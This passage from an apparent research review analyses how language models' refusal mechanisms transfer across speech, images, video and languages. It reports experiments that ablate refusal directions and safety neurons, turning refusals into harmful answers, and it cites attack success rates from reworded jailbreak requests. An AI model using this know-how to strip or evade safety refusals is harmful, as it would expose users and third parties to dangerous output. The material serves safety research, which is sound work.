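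All the recordings were also synthetic readings of written prompts. The backbone may build something like an internal transcript and refuse it as it would refuse text. That would be enough when the words themselves make a request dangerous, but the experiment does not show what happens when the danger is apparent only from the voice, as when a child asks how to use a power drill.

A lower margin often did not change the answer. The table compares the four models that Foo and Lee tested on new categories of harm. The last column gives the share of refusals that became harmful answers after Foo and Lee removed the backbone direction.

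| Model | Harmful requests refused | Margin before | Change at the audio interface | Change in the backbone | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −0.013 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −0.004 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | +0.40 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −0.07 | −6.03 | 0% |

In all four models, the backbone mattered much more than the tested part of the interface. The fifth model, Audio Flamingo 3, showed a similar backbone effect, but Foo and Lee had to calculate and test its direction on the same requests.

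Differences in starting margins may explain why answers changed in some models but not others. Subtracting about 7 would bring Qwen's margin to roughly zero, while Ultravox would still lean strongly towards refusal. This comparison is rough because the margins and answers come from separate runs. DeSTA2.5 receives a written transcript along with the audio, so its reliance on the text backbone is partly built in.

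### Safety neurons for text and images

Li and colleagues looked for the individual neurons behind refusal in the ten vision-language models whose refusal rates they had compared. They searched separately with harmful text and with harmful pictures, and paired every picture with the neutral question used in that comparison.

The search had three steps:

1. A simple classifier picked out neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered.
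2. The researchers set each of these neurons to its average value for harmless requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal fell. They kept a neuron only if its effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons.
3. They switched off the neurons they had found and searched twice more, because backup neurons may become active only when the main ones are off.

This produced 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, but only 0 to 9 visual ones. Li and colleagues then switched off each set and measured refusal on new requests. They tested the harmful questions under eight image conditions, including no image, and the table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over all eight.

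| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful question, text neurons off | Harmful picture, text neurons off | Harmful picture, visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
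| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 | – |

Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal by 43 percentage points on average for harmful questions and by 20 for harmful pictures. The models had refused fewer of the pictures to begin with, so these drops were about 47% of the original refusals for questions and 30% for pictures. This is good causal evidence that models refuse pictures partly with neurons they use for text.

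With the text neurons off, the models still refused about 46% of the harmful pictures, so picture refusals may also depend on something else. But the models also still refused about 49% of the harmful questions, so the search probably missed part of the text mechanism, which could explain many of the remaining picture refusals.

Some of the text neurons affect how a model words a refusal more than whether it refuses. In Qwen3.5-9B, switching them off reduced stock refusal phrases in answers to typed requests about eleven times as much as it reduced actual refusals. The drop in stock phrases does not inflate the figures in the table, because they come from a judge that read the whole answer.

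#### Why the search found few visual neurons

Switching off the single visual neuron found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered refusal by 40 points on other pictures from the collection used to search for such neurons, but raised it by 6.8 points on pictures from outside that collection. About 83% of the harmful pictures in the search came from one dataset, and Li and colleagues suspect that the neurons respond to surface features of those pictures.

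A low count can also have different causes. GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the pictures in the search, so there was little refusal behaviour to trace. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of them, but no neuron passed the test. If refusal of pictures in Gemma depends on many neurons with small effects, this method would not find it. The search tested only the backbone, so it could also miss safety mechanisms in the vision encoder or projector.

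#### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also claim that text safety is concentrated in about five directions, while visual safety needs at least fifty. They searched one layer for the *k* directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and then removed them all from each activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − Σᵢ (*h*·*v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ.

If a few directions carry most of the safety signal, removing them should eliminate most refusals, and removing more should have little further effect. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate in percentage points. Refusals are identified by stock phrases, and random directions serve as a control.

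| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect levels off at about five directions, but it reaches only 5 points, 4 more than random directions produce, so nearly all the refusals remain. The text neurons in the same model had a far larger effect, so these five directions clearly do not contain most of its text safety.

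The evidence that images need fifty directions is also weak. The effect on images grows from 30 points with one direction to 53 with fifty, but the effect of random directions grows almost as much. Subtracting the random effect leaves 25 points for one direction and 28 for fifty. In this model, most of the image effect beyond that of random directions seems to come from the first direction.

Results from other models partly support both halves of the claim. In GLM-4.1V, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points, and removing fifty lowered it by 52. In three sizes of Qwen3-VL, removing fifty directions instead of five increased the effect on images by 9 to 35 points. But Li and colleagues report the random control only for Qwen2.5-VL, where it accounts for most of the increase. The neuron counts are better evidence that the two mechanisms differ, though they don't show how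 many directions either one needs.

### Text refusal directions applied to images and video

Removing text neurons shows that a model relies on them for some pictures, but not whether strengthening the text mechanism would make the model refuse harmful pictures it currently accepts. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this with refusal directions calculated only from typed requests. They asked models to caption safe and unsafe images while they amplified the part of each activation that lay along the text direction.

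At most layers, the models then refused more unsafe images than safe ones, so the text direction carried some information about harm in pictures. But the models also refused many safe images. At layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them.

This happened because the activations for all images shared a component that pointed in the text refusal direction, so safe and unsafe images both had large projections onto that direction. The component did not make the models refuse on its own, since they refused at most 0.5% of safe images without steering. But steering amplified it along with any real signal of harm.

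#### Re-centring with coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared component with images that have no content. Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), works as follows:

1. The model processes 128 plain images in random colours, and MARS averages their activations at one layer.
2. When a user sends a picture, MARS subtracts this average from the picture's activation. This is the re-centring step.
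3. MARS projects the result onto the text refusal direction. If the projection is zero or negative, it leaves the model alone.
4. If the projection is positive, MARS pushes the activation towards refusal. The size of the push is the distance to the nearer of two reference points, the average activations for refused and for accepted text.

Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has a projection of 7, a photograph of a bomb has 9, and the plain coloured images average 8. Without re-centring, the method would push both photographs towards refusal because both projections are positive. Subtracting 8 gives the kitchen −1 and the bomb +1, so the method pushes only the bomb photograph towards refusal.

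The table gives refusal rates in percent for safe and unsafe images without steering, with steering but no re-centring, and with the full method.

| Model | No steering, safe | No steering, unsafe | No re-centring, safe | No re-centring, unsafe | Full method, safe | Full method, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.1 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 (8B) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
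| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 | 11.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 22.9 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

Re-centring made the biggest difference in Molmo2, which refused nearly every image without it. With re-centring, Molmo2 refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. In the two Qwen models, re-centring reduced refusals of both safe and unsafe images, and it narrowed the gap between the two refusal rates.

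Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128 in most models, which suggests that the shared component is easy to estimate. Even a weak text mechanism was useful. LLaVA 1.5 refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests used to calculate its direction, yet MARS raised its refusal of unsafe images by 28 points.

The text directions also worked on video. In a test that paired unsafe videos with harmless-sounding questions, MARS raised refusal from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL and from 26.2% to 78.2% in Qwen3.5, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. D'Incà and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless videos, so some of the gain could be over-refusal.

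Some of the new refusals in the image test may be unnecessary, because the models only had to caption the pictures, and describing a violent photograph is not necessarily harmful. The refusal counts also rely on stock phrases. Steering did not affect four models' accuracy on a test of university-level questions with images, but Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

These experiments show that the backbone can refuse images and videos with the same mechanism it uses to refuse text, if something activates that mechanism. Without steering, harmful pictures often didn't activate it.

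### How the presence of an image changes refusal

The shared image component also matters outside steering. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white image to typed requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. The image clearly changed refusal in 17 of the 22 settings, with models refusing more in ten and less in seven.

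Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, refusing 77.6% of harmless requests that sound risky, up from 50.3%. MiMo-VL became looser, refusing 69.6% of harmful requests, down from 93.9%. Ordinary photographs had about the same effect as a blank image, but neutral text of the same length usually did not.

These results only partly conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text, though Zhang and colleagues argue that they disprove it. Li and colleagues filtered out borderline requests, while Zhang and colleagues included many. For clearly harmful requests in Qwen3-VL-8B, both teams found that a blank image raised refusal by less than two points.

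Images appear to act late, when the model decides whether to refuse. In most settings, the blank image came after the request, yet it still changed refusal. These models process their input from left to right, so the image could not have changed how they had already represented the request. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without an image and 82 with one. When Zhang and colleagues blocked all later positions from attending to the image, the model refused 55.

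They also calculated the average change the image made to the activation at the last input position. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while subtracting it from requests with an image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect.

The text refusal signal changed with the image in three of the five models tested. In the other two, Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals changed but the signal did not. So in at least some models, an image can affect refusal in a way that the text refusal signal does not capture.

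#### Towards refusal or away from it

Findings conflict on whether images push a model towards or away from refusal. D'Incà and colleagues found a shared component that points towards refusal. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that inputs other than text move activations away from the text refusal direction.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, also found that images push a model's activations away from refusal. In all five models they tested, harmless and harmful images shifted the activations in similar directions. When they removed this shift from LLaVA-1.5-7B at one layer, refusal of harmful requests with images rose from 16% to 62%, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The shift partly overlapped with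 the text refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35 across models and layers.

These percentages probably overstate the gain. Yin and colleagues found an average gain of 41 points across models and layers by counting stock refusal phrases at the start of the answer. A judge model that also counted softer refusals found a gain of only 8 points, because it classed many of the original answers as refusals.

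The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. In the blank-image test, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, which fits the results of D'Incà and colleagues. Pixtral and one version of LLaVA-1.5 became looser, which fits those of Yin and colleagues. InternVL3.5-8B is an exception, because a blank image made it looser even though its shared image component caused over-refusal under steering. Another version of LLaVA-1.5 became stricter, so architecture alone does not determine whether a blank image makes a model stricter or looser.

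### Why harmful images trigger refusal unreliably

A shift that all images cause in the same way can change how often a model refuses overall, but it can't separate dangerous images from safe ones. The model can only do that if the content of the image reaches the refusal mechanism. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that it often doesn't. In their pilot test, Qwen3-VL responded safely 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the image.

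Researchers read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B to see what had gone wrong. In 37% of them, the model seemed to miss the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous object but didn't treat it as a safety concern. In one of these, it identified a gun and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. As with low-resource languages, the answers alone cannot show whether the model detected the harm internally.

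Xiao and colleagues also measured attention in the layers where steering triggers refusal most easily. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while dangerous parts of pictures received 3.0% of the attention to the image. The comparison is rough because a dangerous object may occupy a smaller share of a picture than a harmful word does of a short sentence. Attention also shows only where a model takes information from, and that information may not affect its answer.

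Their steering test is more informative. They took the model's average activation for harmful text requests it had refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests it had answered. Adding this difference to the model's activations on the risky image requests made it more likely to refuse them. At some layers, the change affected harmless images much less, which makes it less likely that it simply made the model refuse more of everything.

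The studies are therefore consistent with each other if the model uses much of its text refusal mechanism for images, but images activate it unreliably. Suppose a typed burglary request produces a signal above the model's refusal threshold, but a photograph of the door with a neutral question does not, so the model normally answers it. Removing the text mechanism would stop the model from refusing the typed request and any picture that had previously exceeded the threshold. Strengthening the mechanism would make the model refuse the photograph.

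This account also explains why models refuse spoken requests and requests written in images more reliably than requests whose danger is shown in a scene. Models can recover the words from speech or an image and process them much like typed text, but they must first infer that a scene is dangerous. Training on harmful and harmless pictures could teach models to do this without building a new refusal mechanism.

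## Which properties of the representations predict transfer

A model that learned to refuse requests in English text can also refuse them in other languages, images and speech, but much less reliably in some of these channels than in others. Developers would like to predict the weak channels from a quick measurement, before they translate and grade thousands of answers. The simplest candidate is the similarity of the model's activations, since a refusal learned for an English question should also apply to its Swahili translation if the two produce nearly the same activations.

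### Shared representations of meaning

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models give inputs with similar meanings similar representations, whatever form the inputs take. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

They compared a sentence *x* with its translation *y* and with an unrelated sentence *u* in the same language as *y*. The hypothesis predicts

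sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) > sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*u*)),

where *h* is the activation at a given layer and sim is cosine similarity. They used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In all four models they tested, translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

English often serves as a reference point in these layers. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 2 simple tasks in other languages, such as repeating or translating a word. In the model's middle layers, the activations were closer to English words than to words in the language of the answer. Wu and colleagues found the same with ordinary Chinese text. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step for predicting the next word to activations from an earlier layer. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of Llama 3, this method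 gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself.

The reference language depends on the training data. Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, passed through Chinese when processing English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear reference language, but a sentence and its translation still produced similar activations. A model can therefore share representations between languages without converting everything into English. But the detailed tests used English and Chinese, which both have abundant training data, so they don't show how well the model represents languages with less, such as Yoruba or Bashkir.

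Wu and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on 1,000 captioned photographs. In the models' representations, photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions. They found the same pattern in an audio model, using 1,000 labeled recordings of sounds such as a duck quacking. The audio test did not include spoken sentences.

The evidence for code is less direct. Wu and colleagues considered comparing functions with descriptions of what they do, but found the match too loose to produce similar activations, so they used the logit lens instead. After a comma in a Python list, for example, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English word "and". English words therefore play some part in how the model processes code, but this does not show that the model represents a harmful request written as code similarly to the same request in plain English.

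Interventions showed that later layers use these shared representations. Steering Llama 3 with the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of its Spanish and Chinese text about as well as Spanish or Chinese words did. Replacing part of an image's representation with the English word for another colour changed Chameleon's description of the colour. None of these experiments tested refusal.

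Refusals may not transfer even when a model passes the similarity test. LLaVA's representations of photographs were more similar to those of their own captions than to those of other captions, but LLaVA-1.5-7B refused almost no harmful requests that came with an image.

### The modality gap

Models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions. Training rewards them for giving matching pairs similar vectors, but Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that the image and caption vectors still occupy separate regions. An image can therefore be closer to its own caption than to any other caption and still be far from all of them. The distance between the regions is called the modality gap, and researchers measure it as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector.

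An invented example shows why the direction of the gap matters for safety. Suppose the caption of a harmless scene has activation (1, −1) and the caption of a dangerous one has (1, 1). The matching photographs have (6, −1) and (6, 1), so the gap from caption to photograph is (5, 0). Each photograph is still more similar to its own caption than to the other caption.

If the model refuses whenever the second number is positive, it will treat the photographs exactly like the captions. If it refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 1, it will refuse both photographs, including the harmless one. With a gap of (−5, 0), the same rule would make it answer both. A large gap therefore does no harm if it is at right angles to the refusal direction, but a smaller gap along that direction can make the model refuse harmless inputs or answer harmful ones. This is why re-centring with plain coloured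 images helped D'Incà and colleagues' steering method separate safe images from unsafe ones.

### Training at the layer where meaning dominates

If models represent meaning most similarly across languages in the middle layers, safety training may transfer better when it uses those layers. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this idea in *LASA* (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment).

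The first step is to find the "semantic bottleneck", the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning rather than by language. This involves translating a set of requests into several languages and calculating two silhouette scores at each layer. The first score groups each request with its translations, and the second groups it with the other requests in its language. Both scores compare a request's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group.

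Suppose the Swahili version of the burglary question has an average distance of 2 from its translations and 8 from the nearest other question. Its score for meaning is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If its average distance is 8 from the other Swahili requests and 6 from the requests in the nearest other language, its score for language is (6 − 8)/8 = −0.25. After averaging both scores over all requests, Yang and colleagues choose the layer

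*L* = argmax over *l* of [*S*(meaning, *l*) − *S*(language, *l*)].

In seven models, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. Early layers grouped requests mainly by language, and so did the last layers, where the model prepares an answer in a particular language.

The rest of the training has two steps:

1. The model's weights stay frozen while a small classifier learns to tell harmful from harmless requests using the activations at the chosen layer.
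2. The model then learns to answer with the classifier's verdict as an extra input. When the classifier detects harm, the model receives a short written note that tells it to refuse in the user's language.

#### Results in Swahili and Bengali

Yang and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese and Korean and tested them in ten languages. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B in the two languages where it was weakest. ORPO is another form of preference tuning. HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests, which the researchers translated.

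| Training | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 56 | 27 | 86 | 52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51 | 13 | 67 | 16 |
| DPO | 47 | 15 | 70 | 33 |
| ORPO | 45 | 12 | 56 | 14 |
| LASA | 13 | 5 | 25 | 16 |

The ordinary methods reduced attack success to nearly zero in English but barely lowered it in Swahili on MultiJail. LASA cut the Swahili rate to 13%, but the rate was still 25% on HarmBench. Its advantage was much smaller in Bengali, where supervised fine-tuning matched it on HarmBench and ORPO did slightly better.

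The comparison also favours LASA because its classifier checks every request while the model runs, which the ordinary methods don't do. The result is good evidence that a harm detector trained in three languages also works in Swahili, but weaker evidence about how well refusals transfer without the detector. Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they used a classifier to trigger steering in low-resource languages.

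GPT-4o judged the answers. Humans checked a sample of its labels and found 96.5% correct overall, but only 80% correct for the roughly 20 Swahili answers. This error is probably too small to explain a fall from around 50% to 13%. LASA also preserved scores on general knowledge and mathematics. But Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so LASA may also have made it refuse more of them.

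To test whether the choice of layer mattered, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier at two earlier and two later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The model became less safe the further the classifier was from the bottleneck. The average attack success rate was 2.8% with the classifier at the bottleneck and 8.0% with it at the last layer, compared with 4.4% for the best ordinary method. The classifier and training method were otherwise the same, so the choice of layer probably caused the difference between layers.

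#### General competence and harm detection

Yang and colleagues also found that the classifier worked better in models that knew more Swahili. They measured knowledge with a Swahili version of MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and fitted the curve

accuracy = *c*(1 − *a* e^(−*bM*)),

where *M* is the model's MMLU score and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve explained 98.8% of the variation.

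The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the curve has three adjustable constants and the researchers list only six sizes of Qwen2.5. The fit also compares models of different sizes in one language, and larger models differ in more than their knowledge of Swahili. Most importantly, the curve predicts how accurately the classifier detects harm, not how often the model refuses.

#### Emoji

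LASA's introductory diagram suggests that the approach could work across modalities, but the paper reports tests only on languages and emoji. In the emoji tests, emoji replaced some words in harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Meaning still clear | Meaning obscure |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 29 | 33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 10 |
| ORPO | 3 | 4 |
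| LASA | 3 | 11 |

When the symbols obscured the meaning, LASA did worse than ORPO and about as well as supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues explain that the model has to work out the meaning in several steps, so the harm may not be apparent at the bottleneck layer. This resembles the problem with photographs, where a model may have to combine an object with a question before it can recognise the danger. Some of LASA's failures may be harmless, though. In one example labelled unsafe, the model only explained what the symbols could mean.

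### When a training step helps another channel

Transfer depends partly on similar activations, but an update also has to change the shared weights in a way that helps both channels. Basic calculus gives the condition for this.

Let *L*ₑ be the training loss for refusing an English request and *L*ₛ the loss for refusing its Swahili version. Their gradients, *g*ₑ and *g*ₛ, show how each loss changes with the model's weights θ. A training step on the English request changes the weights to θ − η*g*ₑ, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the Swahili loss after this step is

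*L*ₛ(θ − η*g*ₑ) ≈ *L*ₛ(θ) − η(*g*ₑ·*g*ₛ).

A small English step therefore reduces the Swahili loss if *g*ₑ·*g*ₛ is positive, increases it if the product is negative, and barely changes it if the product is zero.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the step size is 0.1 and the English gradient is (2, 1). If the Swahili gradient is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so one training step on English lowers the Swahili loss by about 0.3. If the gradient for a photograph is (−1, 1), the dot product is −1, so the same step raises the photograph's loss by about 0.1.

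The condition also shows how similar activations help. In a simple layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is the product of *x* and an error signal *e*, which describes how the layer's output should change. The product of the English and Swahili gradients for that layer is then

(*x*ₑ·*x*ₛ)(*e*ₑ·*e*ₛ).

If the two inputs are at right angles, the first factor is zero and the step does not transfer through that layer, however similar the required corrections are. If the inputs are similar but the required corrections conflict, the step harms performance on the other input. Comparisons of activations, such as those by Wu and colleagues, measure only the first factor.

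The approximation predicts equal transfer in both directions, because *g*ₑ·*g*ₛ is the same either way. But Krasnodębska and colleagues found that safety training transferred much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. That difference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the effect of many steps or the way the training software rescales gradients. A small fall in loss may also leave the refusal rate unchanged if the model is still far from refusing.

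Large updates can do damage that a single small step would not. Gemma-2-9B, for example, became much less safe in other languages after Zhang and colleagues trained its safety neurons on English examples alone. Conflicting gradients could explain this, but so could too much training on a narrow set of examples. Measuring the gradients for several languages before training would help distinguish these explanations.

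### How much the safety neurons overlap

A cruder way to predict transfer is to compare the neurons that support refusal in each channel. If two channels use the same neurons, training in one is more likely to change the other. *Who Bridges Safety?* and several related studies measure this overlap, though they define safety neurons differently.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* measures the overlap between two languages' safety neurons by dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either set. If each language has 100 safety neurons and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. High-resource languages overlapped more with one another than low-resource languages did with any other group. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the size of the effect varied widely. The paper attributes this variation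 to overlap, because amplifying English neurons does little for a language with different safety neurons.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* compares languages and modalities in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It divides harmful requests into those where the danger comes mainly from the text and those where it comes mainly from the image. Within one language, the safety neurons for the two types overlapped by about 70–80%. The overlap was about 55–60% between French, Spanish and German, and about 30–40% between Chinese and European languages.

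These figures suggest that refusal transfers more easily between text and images than between languages, although shared language processing may account for some of the 70–80% because both types of request include text in the same language. Li and colleagues, who paired harmful pictures with a fixed neutral question, found far fewer visual safety neurons than text ones. They also used a stricter test, selecting neurons by whether switching them off reduced refusal, while the Qwen3-VL study selected neurons by how strongly they contributed to the model's activations.

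#### Overlap and attack success

In the Qwen3-VL study, languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates. The correlation was −0.81 for dangers in images and −0.70 for dangers in text. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten languages. The 95% confidence interval for the text correlation runs from about −0.92 to −0.13.

The number of safety neurons is also closely related to another predictor, how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests. For each language, the researchers selected the same number of neurons that were highly active for harmful requests, then removed those that were also highly active for harmless ones, so a language has more safety neurons when the two kinds of request strongly activate fewer of the same neurons.

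Neuron overlap with other languages predicted safety less well. Chinese shared the fewest neurons with European languages, but when the danger was in the text, Qwen3-VL's attack success rate was 9.8% in Chinese, compared with 23.8% in French and 21.9% in German. Its developer, Alibaba, probably gave it substantial safety training in Chinese, so its refusals in Chinese may not depend on transfer.

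#### Switching off or training shared neurons

Switching off safety neurons gives better evidence that they matter. In Qwen3-VL, this raised average attack success from 30.7% to 51.2% for dangers in images and from 19.6% to 58.4% for dangers in text. Switching off random neurons changed the rates by less than 5 percentage points.

The contribution of neurons shared between languages is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off all of each language's safety neurons raised attack success by an average of 26 points in Qwen3-8B and 37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off only those shared with English raised it by 9 and 6 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from neurons that are not shared, although the averages cover slightly different languages and the shared sets are smaller.

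*Who Bridges Safety?* found a much larger effect from disrupting pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. It counts two neurons as linked if they are active together unusually often for harmful requests, or if changing the first has a large effect on the second. Disrupting the pathways shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's attack success from 32.5% to 91.7% on one test, while disrupting random pathways had almost no effect. Disrupting the full set of pathways, which includes the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%, possibly because the larger disruption made some answers too garbled to be harmful.

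Training results give weaker support for focusing on particular neurons. In the Qwen3-VL study, training the safety neurons reduced attack success to 6.2% for dangers in images and 5.5% for dangers in text. Training random neurons worked almost as well, reducing the rates to 7.7% and 7.3%.

The researchers also tested whether safety neurons transfer between the two types of danger. Training the neurons found with dangerous text reduced attack success for dangerous images by 45%, and training those found with dangerous images reduced it for dangerous text by 60%. But training random neurons had reduced attack success by 75% for dangerous images and 63% for dangerous text. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different training examples, but it does not show that the transferred neurons had any advantage over random ones.

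### How much unsafe output can differ between channels

Gradients and shared neurons help predict the effect of further training. For a finished model, a theorem in *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the rate of unsafe answers can differ between text and speech inputs.

It compares the distribution of activations for spoken requests, *P*, with the distribution for the same requests as text, *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

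*d* = Σ *P*(*z*) log(*P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)),

where *z* is a possible activation and the sum becomes an integral for continuous values. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If *U* is the share of unsafe answers, then

|*U*(speech) − *U*(text)| ≤ √(*d*/2).

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which two distributions with divergence *d* differ by at most √(*d*/2) in the probability of any event. Each activation leads to an unsafe answer with some probability between 0 and 1, and *U* is the average of these probabilities, so *U* also differs by at most √(*d*/2) between the two distributions.

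A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 0.5 allows up to 50. At 2 the limit reaches 100 points, so a divergence of 2 or more places no limit on the difference.

#### Measurements for text and speech

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence in two models that accept speech. They took harmful requests that three automatic methods (A, B and C in the table) had reworded to get past refusals, and converted them to speech. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, to which the same bound applies.

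| Model | Requests | Divergence | Largest difference allowed | Harmfulness, text | Harmfulness, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | A | 0.02 | 10 | 84 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | B | 0.22 | 33 | 88 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | C | 3.33 | No limit | 62 | 36 |
| InteractiveOmni | A | 3.40 | No limit | 83 | 35 |
| InteractiveOmni | B | 3.13 | No limit | 94 | 33 |
| InteractiveOmni | C | 3.37 | No limit | 68 | 21 |

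Where the bound set a limit, the observed difference was within it. The smallest divergence also coincided with the smallest difference. But in Qwen2.5-Omni, harmfulness fell by about the same amount for methods B and C, despite divergences of 0.22 and 3.33 respectively. Method C's requests relied on formatting that speech does not preserve, so some of the fall for C may reflect lost information rather than safer behaviour.

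In the first row, the two channels had similar activations, so the model's failures in text also occurred in speech. If a system transcribed speech perfectly before the model read it, the divergence would be zero, and all the failures and refusals in text would also occur in speech. Chen and colleagues call this transfer of failures the alignment curse. Making two channels more alike improves safety only if the model is already safe in one of them.

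Refusals can carry over to speech in the same way. For harmful requests without special wording, average harmfulness across five models was 4 in text and 5 in speech, and the divergence could also fall below 2. However, the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase was 10% in text and 26% in speech. Many spoken requests therefore seem to have received harmless answers that did not explicitly refuse.

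#### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies to an average, so it can allow a serious failure in one category. Suppose requests about weapons make up 5% of a test. A model could refuse all of them in text and answer all of them in speech, and its overall refusal rates would differ by only 5 percentage points, well within the limit for a divergence of 0.02.

Refusals can also transfer despite a large divergence. A model might represent every recording with a feature that identifies it as speech. The two distributions would then not overlap and the divergence would be infinite, but refusal rates could still be equal if the refusal mechanism ignored that feature. Similarly, a modality gap doesn't impair refusal if the shift is at right angles to the refusal direction.

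The theorem also assumes that *z* contains everything the model uses to produce its answer. A single token's activation in a middle layer doesn't meet this assumption, because later layers can also use information from other tokens. Divergence is also difficult to estimate when each activation consists of thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish text from speech, so their values are approximate.

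### Related languages and general competence

Developers could predict transfer with the least effort from facts about the languages themselves. The best broad evidence comes from tasks unrelated to safety. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) studied 263 languages from 33 families. They tested models trained on a task in one language on the same task in other languages, without further training.

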